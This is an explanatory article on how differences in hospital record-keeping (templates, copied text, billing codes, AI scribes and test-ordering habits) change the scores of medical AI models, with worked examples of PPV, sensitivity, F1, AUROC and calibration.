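# How differences in hospital record-keeping distort the evaluation of medical AI, and what local test sets cost

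## What is in a patient's record, and how does it become a test of a model?

Hospitals use AI models to find patients with a particular disease, predict who will get worse, and write or summarise notes. Before a hospital relies on a model, someone has to test it, usually by running it on past patients' records and comparing its output with answers that people accept as correct. The score therefore depends on the records as well as the model. Staff in different hospitals record the same illness in different words, fields and codes, so the same model can score differently at two hospitals even when their patients are equally ill. A hospital can find out how a model will do on its own patients by building a local test set, which consists of cases from its own records with the correct answers attached. Building one costs money and takes up clinicians' time.

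Clinical documentation is everything staff enter in a patient's record: notes, form answers, measurements, orders and codes. The electronic health record (EHR) is the software and database that hold it. Some documentation is structured data, meaning entries in fixed fields, such as laboratory values. The rest is free text, which staff type or dictate as prose. *Application of a natural language processing algorithm to early asthma ascertainment* (Wi, Pongdee and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 80% of health care data has no fixed structure.

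### A visit for suspected asthma

An invented patient, a woman of 34, comes to an emergency department after three weeks of coughing and wheezing. A nurse measures her heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen level, types each into its own field, and picks "never smoker" from a list. Most American record systems have similar fields, because the federal government publishes a standard list of data that systems should be able to exchange. The current list, *United States Core Data for Interoperability Version 6* (2025), includes these vital signs, problems, procedures, and each entry's author, the author's role and the time stamp.

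The physician then writes a note. Part of it is free text, which here describes three weeks of cough and wheeze that come and go and are worse at night, with asthma suspected. Another part comes from a template, which is ready-made text or a form that the EHR inserts for staff to complete. If the template's examination paragraph reads "lungs clear" by default, a physician in a hurry may leave it unchanged, and the note then has a wheeze in one paragraph and clear lungs in the next. Software may also draft the note from a recording of the conversation. At Jefferson Health, users of such a tool finished their charts up to 39% faster (Bruce, 2026, *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*).

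The next entries are orders for a blood count, a chest X-ray, and an inhaled bronchodilator, a drug that opens the airways. Each order has a time attached. The blood results return as numbers in fixed fields. The nurse records the bronchodilator dose and may add a sentence saying that the patient is breathing more easily.

Last, a coder turns the visit into diagnosis codes for billing. The physician's final diagnosis was "suspected asthma", and the same wording is coded differently depending on whether the hospital admitted the patient. CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), the official American coding rules, require coders to treat a "suspected" diagnosis at discharge as established if she was admitted. If she went home from the emergency department, she is an outpatient, and the rules forbid the asthma code, so the coder enters her symptoms instead, such as wheezing.

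### Three kinds of system

Some programs extract facts from notes. The Mayo Clinic program that Wi and colleagues tested searches free text for phrases that match written criteria for asthma. It checks whether the phrase is negated ("denied wheezing") and whether it concerns the patient or a relative, then applies rules to decide whether the patient has asthma. A related program for children, described in *Automated chart review utilizing natural language processing algorithm for asthma predictive index* (2018), often misinterpreted the word "cold" in "wheezing without cold".

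Other models use measurements, laboratory values and codes to predict risk, such as the probability that the woman with the wheeze will be back within 30 days. For example, the model in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (November 2026) uses repeated measurements of 39 laboratory values. Hospitals rarely measure all 39 at once, so a separate model estimates the missing values.

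A hospital can ask a large language model to summarise the woman's record, to answer a question about it (has she ever had a lung function test?), or to draft her discharge letter. The scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* (September 2026) sorts the uses of these models into documentation and summaries, decision support, communication with patients, research, and administration. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) divided much the same uses into 121 tasks with the help of 29 clinicians and assembled 35 benchmarks, or standard tests, to cover them.

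### From records to a test set

Building a test set takes five steps: choosing the cases, extracting the inputs, defining the target, assigning reference labels and computing a metric. The Mayo asthma study is a convenient example because its counts are published.

The study drew its cases from 2,595 participants in three earlier studies. It excluded 360 whose asthma began before 2000, 95 who had no electronic records since then, and 242 with asthma-related codes from outside Mayo. That left 1,898 people, 94% of them white, all living in one Minnesota county. These exclusions make sense for checking whether a program reads Mayo's notes correctly. But they also remove patients whose asthma other clinics had documented, even though the program would have to handle such patients in use.

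The inputs are the information the model receives. Here they were electronic records from 2000 onward, including notes by nurses and physicians. The original chart reviewers had also read older, non-electronic records, so where the program and a reviewer disagreed, the researchers rejudged the case using only the electronic record. Otherwise the program would have lost points for missing facts it never received. Bedi and colleagues found this fault in one of their benchmarks, where some of the reference answers contained information from the patient's record that was absent from the input. The fault did not change their ranking of the language models.

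Defining the target means deciding what counts as asthma. Wi and colleagues cite a count of 60 definitions of childhood asthma across 122 publications. Under their own criteria, a physician's diagnosis is enough. Without one, the record must show both cough with wheezing or breathlessness and symptoms that vary substantially or disappear for weeks at a time. A patient who meets both conditions has "probable" asthma, which the study counted as asthma. Supporting signs, such as disturbed sleep or a good response to a bronchodilator, can raise this to "definite". If the invented patient has no firm diagnosis, she counts as having asthma only if her physician wrote that her symptoms come and go.

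A reference label is the answer that counts as correct when someone scores the model. Labels can come from billing codes, which are cheap, or from people who read the whole chart, which is expensive. Mayo used chart readers. When a reader and the program disagreed, two specialists settled the case and corrected the label if the reader had been wrong. This improves the labels but probably also inflates the score a little, because nobody rechecked cases where the reader and the program had made the same mistake. Experts also disagree with each other. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) describes a test in which readers judged, sentence by sentence, whether the record supported a machine-written summary, and individual readers agreed 85% of the time.

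The last step is to compute a metric, which is simple arithmetic if the answer is yes or no but harder if a language model responds in prose. A test item in MedHELM consists of a context (say, a clinical note), an instruction prompt, a scoring method and, usually, a reference answer. For open-ended tasks, graders can use a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for the written output. MedHELM has three language models score each response from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, then averages the nine scores. Tests on real records used to be rare. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2024) reported that only 5% of 519 published evaluations had used real patient data; a year later MedHELM added 12 benchmarks drawn from health records.

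### The metrics

The Mayo results fit in a small table.

| | Chart review: asthma | Chart review: no asthma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: asthma | 89 | 9 | 98 |
| Program: no asthma | 8 | 1,792 | 1,800 |
| Total | 97 | 1,801 | 1,898 |

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of a model's alarms that are correct: 89 / 98 = 0.91. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model finds: 89 / 97 = 0.92. F1 combines the two in a single number from 0 to 1 (some authors multiply it by 100), which is high only if a system finds most true cases and raises few false alarms:

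F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity) = (2 × 89) / (2 × 89 + 9 + 8) = 0.91

The program was also right about 99% of all patients. This figure is higher but less informative, because a program that answered "no asthma" every time would be right about 95% of them and have an F1 of 0.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) warn against F1 in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* because it leaves out the patients the model correctly classifies as not having the condition, and because its value changes if the labels are swapped. In the Mayo table, treating "no asthma" as the condition to be found raises F1 from 0.91 to above 0.99 without changing any prediction.

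PPV also needs care because it depends on how many of the tested patients are ill. Mayo replaced its EHR in 2018, and the researchers retested the adapted program on 100 adults, 80 of whom they had picked because they had asthma codes. PPV was 96%, apparently better than before. But specificity, the share of people without asthma whom the program correctly does not flag, fell from 99% to 88%. In the original group, where 5% had asthma, the new sensitivity (95%) and specificity would produce about 92 true alarms and 216 false ones, a PPV of roughly 30%. This difference shows that a PPV means little without a description of the patients tested. The 30% figure is not a reliable estimate of how the program now performs, because the published percentages imply that the retest included only about 25 people without asthma.

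Risk models produce probabilities, so they need other measures. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of the outcome. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the condition. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate both measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women its AUROC was 0.91, which is good, but it underestimated risk overall. Its probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, while 434 women had cancer. AUROC cannot reveal this underestimate because it uses only the order of the predictions. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but even the highest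 predicted risk would seem too low to justify cancer surgery.

### Internal testing and external validation

Internal testing uses data from the same population that supplied the training data. When the Mayo group adapted its program to the new EHR, for example, it used 152 of 303 children's charts to adjust the program and the other 151 to test it. Van Calster and colleagues define external validation as testing on data from a different place, period or setting. A hospital thinking of buying a model needs a narrower kind of external validation, on data from an institution that supplied none of the training data. Only this kind of test measures portability, which is how well a system keeps its performance at another institution. Wi and colleagues say their adult program may have portability problems at other sites.

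In a project with many hospitals, it is easy to mistake an internal result for an external one. Under the protocol of the *Pediatric precision sleep network*, from July 2026, clinicians and researchers will label notes from the University of Pittsburgh's hospital system, refine a note-reading program on them and then send it to the other sites. A score on the Pittsburgh notes will be an internal result because the program will have been refined on notes from the same hospital system.

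### Evaluation dimensions

An evaluation dimension is one quality that a model is tested for. The October 2025 review *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* takes seven dimensions from an earlier framework and adds an eighth, readability and usability. All eight appear below, along with safety. The review's fairness question concerns harmful or discriminatory text, but the version below is broader so that it also fits models that don't produce prose.

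| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the program find asthma where the chart reviewers found it? |
| Comprehensiveness | Does the discharge summary mention the night-time symptoms as well as the wheeze? |
| Factuality | Does the guideline that the model cites for an inhaler exist, and does it recommend that inhaler? |
| Robustness | Does the answer stay the same if the nurse misspells "wheezing"? |
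| Fairness between groups | Does the program miss asthma more often in Black patients than in white ones? |
| Calibration | Do about 20 in 100 patients return if the model put their risk of returning at 20%? |
| Deployment | Does the summary arrive before the physician sees the patient, and at what price? |
| Readability and usability | Can the patient follow the instructions in her discharge letter? |
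| Safety | Does the draft letter omit a drug allergy? |

A test set that works for one row may be useless for another. The Mayo set had 16 Black patients. If 5% of them had asthma, as in the whole group, that would be about one case, too few to estimate a miss rate. Testing fairness would require more patients and more chart reading, which is one reason each added quality raises the cost.

### The record is a product of the hospital

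The record that all these steps treat as a description of the patient also reflects what the hospital did, and the two are hard to separate. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether someone had ordered the test was associated with survival three years later, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. The likely explanation is that a physician who orders a blood test at three in the morning is already worried about the patient. The data are old, but *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) still lists the same problem: staff test sicker patients more often, and they order tests on suspicion. Codes have a similar weakness.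 *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (February 2025) gives the example of sepsis, where patients who receive an expensive fluid are more likely to get the billing code than patients who receive a cheap one. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* (2025) found in interviews that some clinicians feel uncomfortable asking about a patient's social circumstances, so a blank field may mean only that nobody asked. A hospital that admits patients like the woman with the wheeze will file asthma codes, and a hospital that sends them home will file symptoms. If both use billing codes as reference labels, a model that answers "asthma" will be marked right at one and wrong at the other.

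## Why do hospitals document the same care differently?

Software, authorship, specialty habits, payment rules and reporting duties all affect how staff record the same care, usually at the same time. Care itself also varies. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval*, cites four- to tenfold differences in surgery rates between American regions. Records should reflect such differences because the patients received different care. Documentation differences are those that would remain if the care were identical.

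### Software and templates

In *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions*, Fu, Vassilaki and colleagues (2022) studied how staff record whether older patients can manage daily activities, such as washing and dressing themselves after a fall. They sampled 673 participants in the Mayo Clinic Study of Aging, with records from three institutions, and marked every mention of activities such as dressing, eating and managing money. They also interviewed two geriatricians, a neurologist, three nurses and a physical therapist, all at the academic centre. Each institution had moved to software from Epic, a large American EHR vendor, during the study period.

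| | Academic centre | Community network | Community hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software before Epic | GE Centricity | Cerner | IC Chart and Cerner |
| Year of the change | 2018 | 2017 | 2018 |
| Patients sampled | 200 | 203 | 270 |
| Notes | 1,421 | 4,174 | 981 |
| Mentions of daily activities | 900 | 3,611 | 416 |
| Template text | Heavy use | Heavy use | Almost none |

The team found four common types of template text. Two came from the academic centre's old software. One stated that the patient or a caregiver reported that the patient managed certain tasks unaided, followed by a standard list from cooking to taking medicines. The other stated that the patient needed help, also with a list. The third, from the same centre after it changed to Epic, was a questionnaire on whether the patient had difficulty dressing or bathing, with the answer "No" and a date, followed by a checklist that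 marked dressing, bathing and feeding as "independent". The fourth type, from the community network, was a physical therapist's form with goals, such as moving in bed with moderate assistance within seven days.

Programs that read one sentence at a time can misread the questionnaire. Such a program finds a keyword, such as "dressing", and checks for negation only within the same sentence. Here the keyword is in the question and the "No" is in the next piece of text, so the program misses the "No" and records that the man has difficulty dressing. The default program that Fu and colleagues ran failed on the questionnaire for this reason, but it did not have this problem with the full-sentence templates. The therapist's form can mislead a program in another way, because "moderate assistance" describes a goal, not what the patient can do today.

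A large language model that reads the question and answer together can avoid the first mistake, but it can't resolve a contradiction in the note. Fu and colleagues found notes in which the questionnaire recorded difficulty dressing or bathing, while the checklist below it marked the patient as independent in both. They suspect patients had filled in the questionnaire and staff the checklist. Such conflicts were uncommon, with an F1 of 0.96 for agreement between the two kinds of entry.

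When a hospital changes software, its new records can also differ from its old ones. For a patient the academic centre has followed since 2015, the early notes may have a sentence about dressing and the later ones a question with an answer and a date, even though he dressed himself throughout. But the vendor can't be the only cause of differences, because the network and the community hospital had both used Cerner and only the network's notes were full of templates. Nobody from the community hospital was interviewed, so the interviews don't show why.

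Shared names for types of note would help a little, but local templates would still differ. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing*, from the American research network eMERGE, describes a standard naming scheme as impractical for now.

### Different words for the same facts

In 2017 researchers compared the notes of 298 children at Mayo Clinic with those of 298 children at Sanford Children's Hospital, which used a different EHR. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the two collections was 0.669 for words, 0.944 for topics and 0.971 for concepts related to asthma. The word score is based on the vocabulary as written. In a concept score, different wordings of one idea count as the same, so "SOB", "short of breath" and "dyspnoea" all count as breathlessness.

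Staff at the two hospitals had therefore recorded much the same facts about asthma, but in different words and in different types of note. When a note-reading program is moved to another hospital, adding a missing phrase to it is easier than recovering a fact that nobody wrote down. Mayo's asthma program lost accuracy at Sanford, and adjusting it recovered most of the loss.

The three figures come from different calculations, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much wording matters. An average over thousands of words can also hide a rare phrase that decides a case. Hospitals also document childhood asthma more consistently than daily activities, since physicians nearly everywhere ask about cough and wheeze. In the sample of Fu and colleagues, the community network had about 18 mentions of daily activities per patient and the community hospital had 1.5. Most of that gap came from the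 network having far more notes per patient, but it also had twice as many mentions per note.

### Who writes the note

Staff told Fu and colleagues in interviews that physical and occupational therapists write most of the entries on daily activities. Nurses are supposed to ask about these activities on admission but don't always, and they record the answers in a flowsheet, a grid of entries separate from the notes. Physicians add a short comment at most. If the man who fell never sees a therapist, a program that reads only notes may find nothing about dressing, even though a nurse asked.

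Physicians' seniority also makes a large difference to how they document care. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60,127 daily notes written between 2017 and 2022 in one intensive care unit in Oregon. The median note was 10,690 characters long for residents, who are physicians still in training, and 1,922 for their supervisors, who used the same software.

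Residents had copied half of their text from elsewhere in the chart, compared with 17% for the supervisors. By 2022 the residents' copied share was 56%, and they typed or dictated only 9%. A reviewer checked the copied text in 173 of that year's notes and found at least one error in 86% of them. One note contained the line "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had just had two X-rays. According to another, the team was withholding a drug that the patient was still receiving.

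The 86% figure may overstate the harm from copying. Most of the errors were omissions, which a physician who types every word can make too. The reviewer also couldn't see the typed text, which may have contained some of the missing facts.

Physicians in different specialties tend to write notes differently. Epic's logs for 215,207 American physicians who saw outpatients in 2020 and 2021 show that about 40% took more than three quarters of their text from templates. Another 22% relied mainly on copying, and their notes averaged 6,775 characters, about twice the length of notes by the 7% who mostly typed. (The published shares for all the groups add up to 109%, so they are approximate.) Over half of primary care physicians relied mainly on templates. Surgeons were more likely than others to dictate, and medical specialists were the most likely to copy. A cardiologist, for example, may paste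 a patient's earlier heart scans into each new note to keep the trend on one page. The logs show where the text came from but don't measure the quality of the notes.

Working conditions can affect record-keeping as much as training does. *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025) describes an organisation where clinicians in an early-years programme had the time and tools to take structured notes during sessions. Their colleagues in schools worked in unpredictable classrooms and often wrote structured notes much later or not at all.

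### Payment and reporting

Until 2021, an American physician who wanted to bill for a complex office visit often had to document questions about ten or more organ systems, so many notes contained long lists of entries such as "Eyes: negative. Skin: negative." New rules removed that requirement, partly to make notes shorter. But the average outpatient note grew by 8.1% between May 2020 and April 2023, according to an analysis of 1.7 billion notes reported in EHRIntelligence's *EHR Clinical Note Length Continues to Grow Despite Coding Changes*. The analysis, Epic Research's *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain Bloated*, covers 384 organisations, all with the same vendor and under the same national rule. Notes grew by at least 5% at some of these organisations and shrank by at least 5% at others. Healthcare IT News' *Epic Research shows note bloat increased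 by 8%* reports that organisations that cut back on templates and copying also had shorter notes.

Quality reporting probably has a similar effect. If a hospital must report how many older patients it screened for falls, it has a reason to create a required field with a yes or no answer. A hospital without that duty may record only a phrase such as "steady on his feet", which nobody will count. Staff don't always think carefully about a required answer, though. In the Oregon intensive care notes, 86 of the 521 copying errors were in a safety checklist.

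Hospitals can differ far more in their diagnosis codes than in their patients. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, compared 59,298 admissions at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto with 24,639 children's admissions at Stanford. They chose seven conditions defined by blood tests so they could check the codes against the results. The test results were fairly similar at the two hospitals, but the odds of a matching code were higher at Stanford for all seven conditions, from 2.2 times as high for neutropenia (too few of one type of white blood cell) to 18.4 times for hyperkalaemia (too much potassium). A child with a given potassium result could therefore receive the hyperkalaemia code at Stanford but not in Toronto. Across both hospitals and a group of Stanford adults, on average only about 20% of admissions with an abnormal result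 had the matching code.

Coders may not be responsible for the whole gap. The hospitals store diagnoses in different database structures, so the researchers had to search them differently. Three clinicians checked the Stanford data, but only one checked Toronto's. Toronto's staff also ordered fewer tests per day, so they had fewer chances to notice a problem. Still, none of these differences seems large enough to produce an 18-fold gap.

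Payment is one likely reason for generous coding in the United States, where a recorded complication can move an admission into a better-paid group. Insurers and hospitals disagree about how much of the recent growth in coding is justified. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) used insurers' claims to study anaemia from blood loss around childbirth. At hospitals where use of this code grew fastest, the share of maternity admissions with the code rose from 4.0% in spring 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while the share with transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. At other hospitals, the share with the code rose from 7.9% to 8.2%. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) attributes the growth in coding to sicker patients, revised guidelines and more accurate coding.

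The insurers' comparison is imperfect because the fast-growing hospitals started at half the rate of the others, so part of their rise may be catching up, and because physicians can treat anaemia with iron instead of blood. The AHA's evidence has a more serious flaw. The AHA cites a 5% rise in the case-mix index as a sign that patients are sicker, but the index is an average over payment groups, which depend on the codes, so more thorough coding would raise it even if patients stayed the same. *Upcoding Linked to Up to Two-Thirds of Growth in Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, 2024) avoids some of this problem by adjusting for patients' characteristics and length of stay. In five states, discharges in the most intensive category rose by 41% between 2011 and 2019, compared with an estimated 13% if coding behaviour had not changed. The AHA's explanation is therefore partial at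 best, and the trend began before today's AI tools.

Two maternity patients with the same blood loss can have different codes because their hospitals assign chart reviewers differently. Many hospitals employ staff who review charts for diagnoses that physicians failed to state clearly, but not all of these departments review maternity cases, according to RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*. Those that do often add anaemia from blood loss.

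### Countries

Records also differ between countries, as the Toronto and Stanford hospitals show. Canadian laboratories report glucose in millimoles per litre and American ones in milligrams per decilitre, so the same sample is 5.5 in one record and 99 in the other. Guo and colleagues converted the units before comparing results. They also found that the hospitals had different normal ranges for potassium and platelets, so the same result can be flagged as abnormal at one hospital but not at the other. Drug names also vary by country, so a British nurse records paracetamol where an American nurse records acetaminophen.

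Countries differ in how much their clinicians write. In 2018 Stanford Medicine's *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking* reported that American notes were on average four times as long as those in other countries. The figure is old, but all the notes were written in Epic's software, which suggests that the software was not the main cause of the extra length.

### AI scribes

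If thousands of clinicians use the same AI scribe to draft notes from recordings, their notes should become more alike. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

Some evidence supports the expected effect. Li, Zhou and Blackley (2026) compared 6,026 outpatient notes from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, before and after its clinicians began using two scribes, DAX and Abridge. The patient history section became longer, and a language model could predict its wording more easily, which is a sign of more standard prose. Changes to the assessment and plan were smaller and less consistent. The results also varied by product and specialty.

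Clinicians then edit the drafts to very different degrees. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 sections of Abridge drafts at the University of California, Irvine, with the final versions. A typical change of wording was from "high blood pressure" to "hypertension", but most edits were cuts, and the final notes had 28% fewer everyday terms and 29% fewer clinical ones. The researchers sorted 207 clinicians into three groups. The 175 moderate editors removed about 19 clinical terms on average, 28 heavy editors removed about 142, and four left the terms in every draft as they were. The researchers chose the number of groups, so the groups mean little, but the range is wide and specialty didn't explain it.

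Ambient scribes can change the content of notes as well as their style. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the scribe's notes were longer than the physicians' own but recorded fewer symptom variables, largely because physicians had not described their examination findings aloud for the scribe to record. Summaries were also worse when patients switched between languages. Note quality can also differ between products. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a trial with 18 emergency physicians in which DAX's notes scored 39 on a quality scale and Abridge's scored 36.5.

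The effect of AI scribes on billing is harder to isolate. UCSF found that physicians with a scribe billed 1.81 more units of work per week, but they also saw 0.8 more patients, and insurers did not deny more of their claims. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* reports that the share of new-patient visits with high-intensity codes rose by 12 to 20 percentage points at six health systems. Those figures cover 2018 to 2024, which includes the 2021 billing change and years before most scribes arrived.

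Scribes seem to make patient histories more uniform among clinicians who use the same product. But hospitals now also differ in which product they bought, how often their clinicians use it, and how heavily those clinicians edit its notes. RheumNow reports that only 32% of users had the scribe running in more than half of their visits, so a single hospital's records will contain notes written with and without a scribe. None of these studies compared two hospitals' notes before and after both adopted a scribe, which would directly test whether scribes reduce the differences between hospitals.

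### Useful and accidental differences

Some of this variation helps patients. A physical therapist needs to record a goal and a target date for a patient moving in bed, which would be clutter in a surgeon's note. A supervising physician can be brief because the resident has already written three pages. A questionnaire that patients complete themselves may reveal a difficulty that no clinician asked about.

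Other differences have no clinical purpose, such as those caused by a two-day-old line about imaging or a diagnosis code that depends on which charts the reviewers open. Much of the length of notes may also be habit. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* describes new templates for general medicine on three hospital campuses, which shortened the average inpatient note by 40%. Physicians adopted them quickly, although many had personal templates. The reduction in length doesn't show whether the shorter notes left out anything useful.

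Making every record uniform would have a drawback, however. Fu and colleagues warn that templates can remove the clinician's reasoning from a note. For example, a program can easily read "Dressing: independent", but the entry leaves out that the patient now needs forty minutes to dress.

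## How does a difference in documentation change a model's score?

A model could score differently at two hospitals with identical patients if the hospitals kept their records differently.

### A patient, a record and a label

Let z be a patient's true state, here ill or healthy, let h be the hospital, and let x be the record its staff produce. The same illness can lead to many different records, so we write P(x | z, h) for the probability that a patient in state z ends up with record x at hospital h. Suppose the woman with the wheeze has asthma. Her record contains an asthma code at a hospital that admits her and a wheezing code at one that sends her home.

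The model is a function f(x), which equals 1 if it flags the patient and 0 if it doesn't. The reference label usually comes from the record too, through a rule g(x), such as "the chart contains an asthma code" or "a reader finds that the written criteria apply". A score summarises how often f and g agree. One ingredient is the share of patients whom the model flags and whose label is also positive:

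share of confirmed finds at h = P(ill) × P(f = 1 and g = 1 | ill, h) + P(healthy) × P(f = 1 and g = 1 | healthy, h)

The shares of false finds, misses and correctly unflagged patients have the same form. Suppose two hospitals treat the same patients, run the same model and apply the same labelling rule. Then P(ill), f and g are the same at both. The other probabilities still depend on h, because they depend on which records the staff write. All four shares can therefore differ between the hospitals, and so can any metric computed from them.

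The formula needs its second term because a healthy patient counts as a confirmed find when the model and the label both wrongly mark the patient as sick. This happens because the patient's true condition affects the score only through the record.

*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) lists the usual statistical explanations for why a model fails in a new place. They include differences in how sites code the predictors and the outcome, measurement error, predictors that a site can't measure, and missing data. In the notation above, these all change P(x | z, h) or the labelling rule. Real hospitals also differ in their case mix, P(z), so a gap between a model's scores at two real hospitals combines both kinds of difference.

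### A thousand identical patients

Suppose hospitals A and B have the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have asthma, and run the same note-reading program. Suppose also, for now, that the labels are perfect.

At hospital A, the program finds 90 of the 100 patients with asthma and wrongly flags 10 healthy patients. At hospital B, staff have recorded the asthma of 30 patients only in a form that the program can't read, such as a scanned letter. The program finds 90% of the other 70, which is 63. Hospital B's template also contains the question "History of asthma?", with the answer on the next line. The program misses the answer "No" and wrongly flags 50 more healthy patients.

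| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and found | 90 | 63 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 37 |
| Healthy but flagged | 10 | 60 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 890 | 840 |
| PPV | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

F1 at hospital B is (2 × 63) / (2 × 63 + 60 + 37) = 126 / 223, or about 0.57. The share of patients the program classifies correctly falls much less, from 98% to 90%, because most patients are healthy.

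The two faults lower F1 by about the same amount. The unreadable records alone would reduce it to 0.73 by lowering sensitivity to 0.63, with PPV still at 0.86. The misleading question alone would reduce it to 0.72 by lowering PPV to 0.60, with sensitivity still at 0.90. A hospital that looked only at F1 couldn't tell whether it needed to give the program more documents or fix how it reads templates.

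But the labels at hospital B are unlikely to be perfect. If the hospital makes them with software that can't read the scanned letters either, only 70 patients might be labelled as ill. The program finds 63 of them, and F1 rises to 0.65. If the labelling software also misreads the template question in the records of the same 50 healthy patients, 120 patients have a positive label and the program flags 113 of them. F1 is now 226 / 243, or 0.93, which is higher than at hospital A. The program still misses 37 of the 100 people with asthma and flags 60 who don't have it.

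A milder version of this problem recurs in tests of clinical models. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* calls it incorporation bias, which occurs when the people who decide the outcome use the model's inputs or result to decide it. The review recommends assessing the outcome independently but acknowledges that this isn't always possible, particularly for conditions that physicians diagnose by consensus from all the available information.

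### Unfamiliar wording and layout

P(x | z, h) affects a score most simply when the model misreads a fact that is in the record. Physicians at the Inselspital, a hospital in Bern, often list a stroke patient's other illnesses and risk factors together in one section, where another hospital might enter each as a separate diagnosis. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* describes a language model tuned on notes from the hospital's sleep centre. The model's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each condition) was 0.92 on Bern notes and 0.88 on 250 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. The researchers think the model may have learned to rely on Bern's habit of grouping conditions. That is plausible, but the drop is small and the two sets of notes differ in much more than layout.

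*Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) reports a larger drop in its tests of programs that look for biased descriptions of patients. A version of GatorTron, a language model for clinical text, had an F1 of 0.96 on obstetric and gynaecological notes like those it had trained on, but 0.71 on MIMIC-IV notes from Boston. A second version, which differed only in the training method, did very slightly better on the obstetric and gynaecological notes but had an F1 of 0.60 on the MIMIC-IV notes. Someone choosing between the two by their scores on the first set would have picked the one that did worse on the second. Part of the drop probably comes from the change of specialty, because the words that signal bias may differ between maternity notes and other notes.

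General-purpose language models have reduced this problem. In 2024, *Large language models outperform traditional natural language processing methods* reported that older text tools for inflammatory bowel disease were accurate at the institution they were built for, but documentation styles limited their use elsewhere. GPT-4 did better across institutions, on notes that spanned ten years and many templates. The older tools had taken nearly two years to build and test, while writing the prompts for GPT-4 took three months.

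Such models can still produce more false finds at some sites than at others. *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* tested three language models on reports of procedures in which a cardiologist threads a tube into the heart's arteries. The models had to identify reports in which the cardiologist had also opened a narrowed artery. The performance of all three varied significantly between sites, mainly in specificity. This looks more like the misleading template in the worked example than the scanned letters. Some sites contributed few reports, though, so their individual figures are unreliable.

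### What staff measure, and when

Whether a record has a potassium result depends on the clinician as well as the patient. In the Boston data from 2005 and 2006, the timing of an order often predicted survival better than the result did. A model that learns from such timing is partly learning what clinicians suspected. This helps at the hospital where it was trained, but may help less elsewhere because staff may order the same test for other reasons.

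In 2021 researchers tested how well this kind of information transfers between hospital settings. They built models to predict when a patient would start vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. The data covered 12,999 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, 2,137 at a Memphis hospital, and 59,750 admissions to general wards in Memphis. Each model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to give a probability. Some inputs were age, vital signs and laboratory results. Other inputs recorded only whether staff had taken a measurement in the past hour, in the past eight hours, or at all.

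Among models tested where they were trained, those that used both the timing and the results of measurements always did best. In Boston, a model that used only the timing had about the same AUROC as one that used the results, at least within six hours of the drug. In Memphis, the Boston timing model was often no better than chance.

Boston staff measured lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during shock, within 24 hours in 85% of the intensive care patients who received vasopressors and 63% of those who didn't. In the Memphis intensive care unit, the figures were 20% and 10%. A model that had learned in Boston to lower its risk estimate when lactate is missing would do so for about four in five of the Memphis patients who went on to receive vasopressors.

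Timing inputs were still useful where record-keeping habits were similar. Adding them improved AUROC in 21 of 24 comparisons when the researchers moved models between the Memphis wards and the Memphis intensive care unit, but in only 2 of 24 when they moved Boston models to Memphis.

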